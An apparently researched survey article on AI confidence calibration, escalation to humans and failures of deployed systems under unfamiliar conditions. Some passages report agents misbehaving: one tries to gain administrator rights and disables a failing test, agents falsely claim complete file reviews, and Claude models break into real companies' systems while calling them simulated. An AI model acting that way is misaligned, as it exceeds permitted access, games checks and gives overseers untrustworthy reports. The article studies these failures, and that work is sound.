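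They therefore trained a separate calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training data contained equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from a second dataset. The test was half SQuAD and half a third dataset, which neither the model nor the calibrator had seen. The table shows the largest share of questions each method could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets.

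| Confidence signal | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| The same calibrator with Monte Carlo dropout | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The model was right on about 60% of the mixed questions, so by the formula above, a perfect ranking would let it answer about 75% of them (60% divided by 80%) at 80% accuracy. The calibrator without dropout closed about 29% of the gap between softmax and a perfect ranking at 80% accuracy, but only 18% at 90%, the standard that would apply if an error were as bad as ten escalations. Adding dropout helped further but required running the model 30 times per question.

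The calibrator's advantage came mostly from the mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from other datasets. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from another dataset, it was hardly better than softmax. Without passage length as an input, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage lengths differ greatly between the datasets, so the calibrator was probably using them partly to recognize unfamiliar questions. Passage length might not help if unfamiliar questions came with passages of the usual length.

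Some of the apparent overconfidence also came from grading. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers that had been marked wrong for one pair of datasets and found that 62% were acceptable alternative answers or slightly different extracts from the passage.

*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) found smaller benefits when comparing calibrators, dropout and label smoothing on 17 datasets. None of these methods consistently beat plain softmax, and their gains on unfamiliar data were negligible. This doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because the 2022 study trained its calibrators only on familiar data and assessed the datasets separately instead of mixing them.

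Other researchers have looked for better ways to rank cases. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) replaced softmax confidence with margins based on the classifier's raw scores, which ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably under moderate shift. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) used scores based on likelihood ratios, which also beat existing methods under covariate shift. These methods can improve the risk-coverage curve, but an operator still has to choose a threshold.

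Coverage at a fixed accuracy hides this difficulty because researchers calculate it from the correct answers to the test questions, which an operator in a new setting doesn't have. The cascade in *JEV-as-a-Judge* sets its threshold using a small number of labelled cases from the new workload, and escalates everything if no threshold meets the accuracy target. Escalating everything may sometimes be the best available choice. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a calibrated selector raised coverage and lowered selective risk on TriviaQA. But on Natural Questions, which uses real search queries, better confidence scores showed no clear advantage over declining every question.

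## Do AI agents know when their own work will fail?

An agent often has to decide whether to ask for help long before anyone can check its work. Researchers have tested whether agents can predict their own failures, but most of these tests vary how hard the tasks are, not how familiar they are, so they provide little direct evidence about distribution shift. A few come closer to testing it by disrupting the agent's working conditions partway through.

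### Forecasts on hard software tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. A second agent, running the same model, then estimated the probability that the first agent would succeed. It could read the code but not run the tests.

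Some of these forecasters saw only the task and the existing code, before any work began. Others saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the work, or the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). One forecaster that saw the finished patch had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
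| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE after the work | 42% | 66% | 37% |
| ECE after looking for bugs | 30% | 53% | 24% |

Before and after the work, all three models predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved. Their ability to rank successes above failures was also close to chance, especially for finished patches. AUROC was slightly higher for all three when they forecast success before the work than when they reviewed the finished patch, even though they had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. On one task, a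 forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because a browser setting would be hard to identify. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave 82%, and the patch failed. But with only 22 to 35 successes per model, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC of 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction (success or failure) on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

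The agents' confidence fell as they worked, but the drop mostly did not indicate which tasks would fail. Claude's average forecast went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. It fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 on tasks that failed, so an operator who escalated whenever confidence dropped sharply would have been slightly more likely to interrupt a task that was going to succeed. GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount on both. Gemini's forecasts became somewhat better at distinguishing the two, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

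Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models but roughly doubled the cost per patch, from $0.23 to $0.52. Standard reviewers gave at least 70% confidence to 72% of the failed attempts, while bug-hunting reviewers did so for 45%. A useful review should lower confidence more on bad patches than on good ones, but the bug hunt lowered GPT's confidence by 11 to 12 points on both. It lowered Claude's confidence by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, but neither difference was statistically significant.

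### Calibration without discrimination

If GPT's bug-hunting reviewer only lowers all the confidence estimates, a formula can do the same with less compute. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts each stated confidence into a probability. It cut the ECE of GPT's standard reviews from 42% to 1%. The curve keeps the patches in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

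Even with an ECE of only 1%, calibrated confidence hardly helps an operator decide which patches to check. If the scores of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 means that 95% of patches have a calibrated confidence between about 23% and 48%. Only about 1% would reach 50%, the threshold for accepting a patch without review if a bad patch costs just twice as much as a review. Even with an AUROC of 0.70, the top of its confidence interval, only about 1% would reach 75%, the threshold if a bad patch costs four times as much. The recalibrated system therefore protects the operator from bad patches by sending nearly all patches, good and bad, to a human.

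The rescaling also depends on the 35% success rate. If GPT were given harder tasks and succeeded on only 15% of them, but its stated confidence stayed the same, the rescaled forecasts would still average about 35%.

Some ways of combining forecasts improve ranking but worsen calibration. Taking the higher of the forecasts made before and after the work gave GPT its best AUROC, 0.68, but an ECE of 44%. An operator with enough labelled tasks from the same setting could correct the calibration and keep the better ranking.

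### Better discrimination in other tests

Agents' forecasts are sometimes more informative than this. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Short tasks may be easier to rank because they vary more in difficulty than SWE-bench Pro tasks, nearly all of which are hard.

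They also offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for a successful program and cost $1 for a failed one. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted bad contracts. After seeing some of its own failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it had in effect only raised its threshold for accepting a contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

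On longer software tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for the forecast, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent and prompted it to consider signs of confusion. I expect an agent to judge its own unfinished work more favorably, but the two studies also used different models and tasks, so those could also explain the difference.

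Training can improve an agent's forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating at every step a confidence that matched the eventual outcome. In a text-based household game, the ECE fell from 42% to below 12%. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts from three environments, the AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

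Part of that gain can be explained by step number and output length. A predictor that used only these two cues scored between 0.79 and 0.86, beating the trained confidence in two of the three environments, presumably because failed attempts tend to run longer. With the influence of both cues removed, the trained confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, so it reflected more than step number and output length. Hathidara found that the trained agent could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but that telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was harder. The signal is therefore more useful for choosing which tasks to hand over at the start than for deciding when to stop partway through.

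### From confidence to escalation

An agent with good forecasts may still use the wrong threshold for escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers considered a comment toxic. Each model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. In most of the tests, the prompt also stated how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases. The researchers varied this accuracy to estimate each model's implicit threshold, which is the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

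| Model | Implicit threshold |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't say how serious an error would be. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower its escalation threshold by 38 percentage points without changing any other setting.

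The researchers then removed the accuracy statement and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on some comments. If its work shifted from those loan applications to those comments, it would go from escalating too often to escalating too rarely.

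Telling the models the costs and letting them reason at length helped. When an error was four times as costly as an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct escalation decisions rose from 62% to 79%, and GPT-5-mini's from 65% to 87%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation. With the original wording, it then made the correct decision in 100% of cases, including those about film preferences, which the fine-tuning had not covered.

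The perfect score depended on the accuracy statement, which appeared in the film prompts too. The model only had to read the figure and do the arithmetic. Without the statement, the score fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested, because the model invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. An invented figure does little harm when the penalty for an error is so small or so large that the decision is obvious. But when the penalty for an error was four times that for an escalation, only 48% to 68% of decisions were right. In an unfamiliar setting, nobody knows the true accuracy, so the prompt can't supply it.

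These experiments infer confidence from behaviour, so they don't show whether confidence causes a model to hold back. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this on factual multiple-choice questions by measuring each model's confidence before giving it the option to abstain. For GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did.

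The causal evidence comes from an experiment that changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model. The experiment used the average difference between the model's internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference while the model worked lowered the abstention rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. About two thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence and about a quarter from changes in how the model used its confidence.

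But abstaining more often didn't help Gemma much. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 54% when it answered 93% of them to only 59% when it answered a third. Its confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.62), and Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that abstention drew on any better internal information about which answers were right. They didn't test unfamiliar kinds of questions, but if confidence drives abstention, a model whose confidence stays high after a distribution shift will probably keep answering.

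Operators also can't rely on the model to apply a written threshold exactly. When told to answer if it was more than 46% confident, GPT-4o still abstained about half the time at 80% confidence, as measured from its rescaled token probabilities.

### Faults and missing information

Two benchmarks come closer to testing distribution shift by interfering with the agent's environment. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight recent models as household agents in a simulator, on 100 tasks that ranged from simple gestures to chores with several steps. In about half of the runs, the simulator introduced at least one fault, such as making the agent drop an object or stop short of its destination. The simulator gave no error message, so the agent had to notice the fault from the next image and the accompanying scene description.

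Before starting, each agent predicted which of the task's requirements it would meet and gave its confidence. Afterwards it judged which ones it had met. The ECE ranged from 14% to 55% before the task and from 9% to 35% after it. Most of this error came from overconfidence. But the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.87 before and 0.69 to 0.86 after, far better than on the software tasks. The wider range of difficulty probably explains part of this difference. The models are also newer, and the AUROC here is based on whether a prediction was right, so correctly predicting partial failure counts as a success.

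The agents were bad at noticing when they had lost progress. After a fault made one agent drop its bread, it saw its empty hand and concluded with 88% confidence that it had eaten the bread, which was lying in view on the floor. Another dropped a mop it needed and reported with 99% confidence that nothing relevant had changed. Yang and colleagues pooled the calibration results for runs with and without faults, so the results can't show how much the faults worsened calibration.

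Recalibration on other tasks from the same benchmark lowered the ECE for every model and type of report. The largest improvement was in Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgments about the effect of its latest action, where the ECE fell from 20% to 0.03%. This improvement was also the least useful, because the AUROC was only 0.53 and the recalibrated confidences were so similar that they all fell into a single bin.

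In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put faults into otherwise solvable coding tasks. In one, the agent had to edit a folder that only an administrator could change. By its fifth step, it had seen enough to establish this, but it kept trying, attempted to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test. Across the faults that required outside help, agents collected enough evidence of the problem in 98.6% of runs, yet in about a third of runs they continued until they hit a limit, usually the 80-step budget.

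Giving the agents an explicit tool for escalating to a human cut the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. This suggests that many agents could recognize the obstacle but didn't treat stopping as an acceptable outcome. The tool led to a few unnecessary escalations and barely helped one small model, which rarely used it. Chen and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so their results concern whether agents act on evidence of an obstacle, a problem that even perfect calibration wouldn't solve.

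Agents do worse when the obstacle is a gap in their instructions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each task and let agents ask a simulated human for them. On database queries, four models solved 86% to 91% of tasks with full information but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask. Their questions covered 14% to 61% of the gaps, and for some models roughly half or more of the questions were irrelevant. The pass rate is a strict measure because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. Still, an agent that doesn't notice a gap has no reason to lower its confidence.

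A human can't count on an agent's final report to disclose what the agent missed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files that were small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of runs the agents didn't open every file, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The tasks were ordinary and the tools worked, so unfamiliar conditions can't explain the false reports.

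### How often deployed agents stop

In real use, coding agents do stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did so in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software vendor Cosmic's account of Anthropic's findings.

Anthropic also used Claude to classify why the agent stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
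| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops concern what the user wants, or information and permissions the agent lacks. None of the five categories covers doubt about whether finished work is correct, which the forecasts on SWE-bench Pro were meant to measure. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In some of those cases, the agent perhaps should have asked.

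The data don't record whether the agent would have failed without the user's answer, so they can't be used to calculate selective risk or AUROC. Anthropic also grouped the tasks by complexity, not by how unusual they were, and an agent that asks more often on complex work may not do so on unfamiliar work.

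## Which deployed systems failed confidently in unfamiliar conditions?

Unlike usage statistics, accident investigations and hospital studies can show what was unusual about a case, whether the system called on a human in time, and what happened next.

### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so the road was familiar, but Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

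The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
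| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected her steady movement across the road. The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, but the system wasn't designed to respond to them by slowing the car or warning the operator.

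Even after the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car had enough room to stop for much of this time. Braking within the software's limits would have stopped it in about 140 feet, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The car was about 160 feet away when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle.

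The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the collision. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. Uber's system switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

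This is the best-documented case in this section because an independent agency had the car's own data. But the published table gives only the labels, not their probabilities, so we can't tell whether the software assigned a high probability to each wrong label or nearly equal probabilities to several labels.

### A collision misread as a side impact

Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco had no operator on board, so they could escalate only to remote staff. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car also hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with her trapped underneath.

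Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to Exponent, the car moved a second time because its software classified a frontal collision as a side impact. The woman was so close to the car that just before impact its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software then relied on tracking data that put her beside the car.

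A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software instead directed the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this.

The car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. It stopped again only because the trapped woman disturbed the rotation of its wheels and the software detected a fault. Koopman (2024), a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. He argued that it should have waited for remote staff before moving.

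The critical error was about where the woman was. The software also had trouble tracking her as a pedestrian, but when responding to a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. Exponent therefore concluded that the unstable classification didn't contribute to the choice of response.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Cruise called the impact unavoidable in its summary. Exponent wrote only that it "may not have been avoidable", and calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. She had only just landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had to react instantly. Koopman still counted this as a missed chance, partly because the car had tracked her up to the first collision. Exponent and Koopman agreed that an attentive human driver would have known that something had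 happened and would have remained stopped instead of moving again.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company hadn't told the regulator about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce.

The record is detailed but not independent. Quinn Emanuel represented Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and the public version of Exponent's analysis omits much of the description of how the software works. Koopman advised readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

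### Missed sepsis

Many US hospitals use software from Epic, a medical-records company, to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts a clinician when the score reaches a threshold. If a patient with sepsis scores below the threshold, the software alerts nobody, which is a failure to escalate.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

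According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tests of the first version of the sepsis model at other hospitals found AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Unfamiliar patients probably explain only part of this. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also pointed to the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a score that relies on them may rise only after the doctor has noticed the problem. The first version of the model was also tested against outcome labels that didn't follow clinical definitions of sepsis, which could have made it look better in Epic's tests than in later ones.

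Across four health systems, the second version of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the first on the same patients, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But hospitals still can't safely copy each other's alert thresholds, even though the model had been tuned on each site's historical data. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

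This evidence is much stronger than evidence from a single crash, because researchers could compare thousands of scores with what happened to the patients. More than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the system's first version in August 2025.

### Zillow's house-price forecasts

The US property website Zillow also bought houses, using forecasts of what it could resell them for a few months later. During the unusual pandemic housing market of 2021, it bought many houses for more than it could recover. In November it wrote down their value by $304 million and announced that it would close its house-buying business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that prices had moved in both directions by much more than the company's models had allowed for.

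If so, the forecasts were overconfident, and the new market conditions were at least part of the reason. But the evidence comes mainly from Zillow's statements to investors, which don't show the model's confidence in its estimates for individual houses or how often it referred doubtful ones to a person. Zillow also chose to expand quickly, which would have made any forecasting error more expensive.

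### Agents that called real systems simulated

Several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

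Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and took data from it. An internal research model concluded that it was working in a copy of the internet, but later realized the systems were real and stopped.

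Anthropic at first accepted the models' statements as evidence of what they believed, but withdrew that conclusion in a later assessment, published in September. Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of its work with clearer signs that they were real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Analysis of its internal activations weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. The models' stated belief may therefore not have been a sincere mistake.

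The September assessment also added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and then broke into outside systems. This is a different problem from a model seeing no reason to stop. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the others.

Anthropic investigated its own models, but it published the Mythos 5 transcript so others could check its analysis. It also arranged an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

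### Waymo's cars in a blackout

The opposite failure, too many requests for help, stopped robotaxis across San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and to traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's software correctly treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends remote staff a confirmation request before the car crosses.

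Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused a surge of confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some replies. Cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and some blocked other robotaxis. The mayor said the city had heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and he had phoned the company's chief executive to get them off the road. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the following afternoon.

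Even a small software error could have overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff during the outage. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the company had about 1,000 cars in the city. If about 70 remote agents were on duty, the number Waymo reported in 2026, simultaneous requests from 7% of those cars would have occupied all of them and left nobody for other cities. Staff who can handle requests when cars meet unusual situations at different times can be overwhelmed when one event affects the whole fleet.

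Waymo said it had added the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark signals "more decisively".

Waymo's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the company didn't publish the number of requests, the length of the delays or the share of stopped cars that were waiting for a reply. Before Waymo described the backlog, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith listed this among several possibilities, including that the cars had rejected the advice they received or that Waymo had a poor system for deciding which requests to answer first. The order matters when one stopped car blocks another, because the car behind can't move until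 the one in front does.

### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

The first version of Epic's sepsis model, which had missed so many cases at Michigan, produced a flood of alerts when the pandemic reached US hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it:

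| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

At the earlier rate, the smaller number of patients would have triggered only about 620 alerts a day. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. This relieved the staff, but they no longer received the model's warnings about any patient.

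The extra alerts may not have been wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a good model would have given them higher scores. The study didn't measure accuracy, but it does show that a change in patients can sharply increase the workload even if the model is still right. The alerts may also have been less useful, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, not a new virus.

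### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand

Google's tool for detecting diabetic eye disease also escalated often when clinics in Thailand began using it. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines its use at 11 clinics. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and the tool rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images (21%) because they fell below its quality standard for grading.

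When the tool rejected an image, the patient could be referred to a specialist at another hospital, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some patients therefore faced an extra trip they might not have needed. But refusing a poor image may have been right, since the tool could have missed disease that the image didn't show clearly. The rejection rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the refusals were right. Researchers would need to compare the rejected patients' later diagnoses with the results the tool would have given.

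### What such cases can show

These cases show that deployed systems can fail to call for help in unfamiliar conditions, or call for it too often, but not how common either failure is. Investigators study a robotaxi that drags a pedestrian, but nobody publishes a report when a car correctly asks for help at a strange junction. The Cruise crash was the first time one of the company's cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. Companies also control much of the evidence. Cruise showed journalists a video that left out the dragging, and Anthropic missed one of its four incidents in its first search.

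Most of the public records also lack the system's internal confidence, so we can't tell from them whether better calibration would have helped. Uber's software might have had low confidence in every label and still done nothing, because its design didn't connect low confidence to a warning. Without that connection, a better confidence score would have been useless. Cruise's software might have rated a side impact as nearly certain, or it might have picked the most likely of four directions without checking how likely it was. The sepsis studies are the main exception, since they compare the model's scores with patients' outcomes.

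Ordinary faults in design and management contributed to many of the failures, and may sometimes explain them better than poor calibration does. In Fortune's report on the blackout, Koopman said that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and he argued that the company should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. If he is right, the blackout offers little evidence about calibration, because the cars' requests for help may have been reasonable and Waymo had too few people to answer them.

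In the months before the Cruise crash, the company had faced heavy criticism because its stranded cars blocked traffic. Koopman also suggested that this pressure could have encouraged a design that moved a car out of the way after a collision without waiting for a human. Neither Exponent nor Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's wider safety practices, so the public evidence can't confirm his suggestion.

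## Can classifiers be recalibrated with little data from the new setting?

A hospital that installs a classifier tuned elsewhere may have a few dozen labelled films, thousands of unlabelled ones, or none yet. Temperature scaling fitted to the old data often fails after a shift, so developers have looked for methods that use whatever data the new setting has. Most of these methods can correct an escalation threshold, but they can't restore the ranking if the classifier's confidence no longer separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

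### A few labels

The simplest remedy is to label some cases from the new setting and fit the temperature again. If a group of cases with similar confidence has accuracy $a$ and someone labels $n$ of them, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident about a group of cases and right on 80% of them. With 50 labels, the standard error is 5.7 points, so measured accuracy falls between about 69% and 91% in 95% of samples, which is too wide a range to show reliably that the model is overconfident. With 500 labels, the standard error is 1.8 points and the range is about 76% to 84%, which excludes 90%.

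These are labels within one group. If the cases are spread evenly over ten groups, 500 random labels provide only about 50 per group. High stakes make the job even harder. If the threshold is 99% and accuracy above it has dropped to 97%, a sample of 50 of those cases contains no errors 22% of the time.

Temperature scaling needs fewer labels because it uses them all to fit a single number. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a flexible model retrained on a few new labels may fit their noise and become overconfident.

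*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested how well classifiers can be recalibrated with 16 labels from the new setting. The classifiers were eight small language models acting as judges, each of which outputs the probability that another model's answer is right. Each judge was moved from each of eight tasks, such as mathematics, coding and summarization, to each of the others, making 448 transfers in all. "Harm" in the table is the share of transfers in which recalibration made the Brier score worse than leaving the judge unchanged.

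| Recalibration | Data from the new task | ECE | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 39% | – |
| Temperature scaling on the old task | None | 28% | 13% |
| Temperature scaling on all seven other tasks | None | 27% | 17% |
| Platt scaling on the old task | None | 37% | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | Unlabelled | 37% | 34% |
| Platt scaling with label-shift correction | Unlabelled | 44% | 49% |
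| Temperature scaling on the new task | 16 labels | 25% | 9% |
| Platt scaling on the new task | 16 labels | 26% | 12% |

Temperature scaling on 16 new labels did best on both measures. Its lead over temperature scaling on the old task is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for harm are nearly the same (0–24% and 2–26%). But when the researchers repeated the experiment with answers from a different model, scaling on the new labels did harm in only 5% of transfers.

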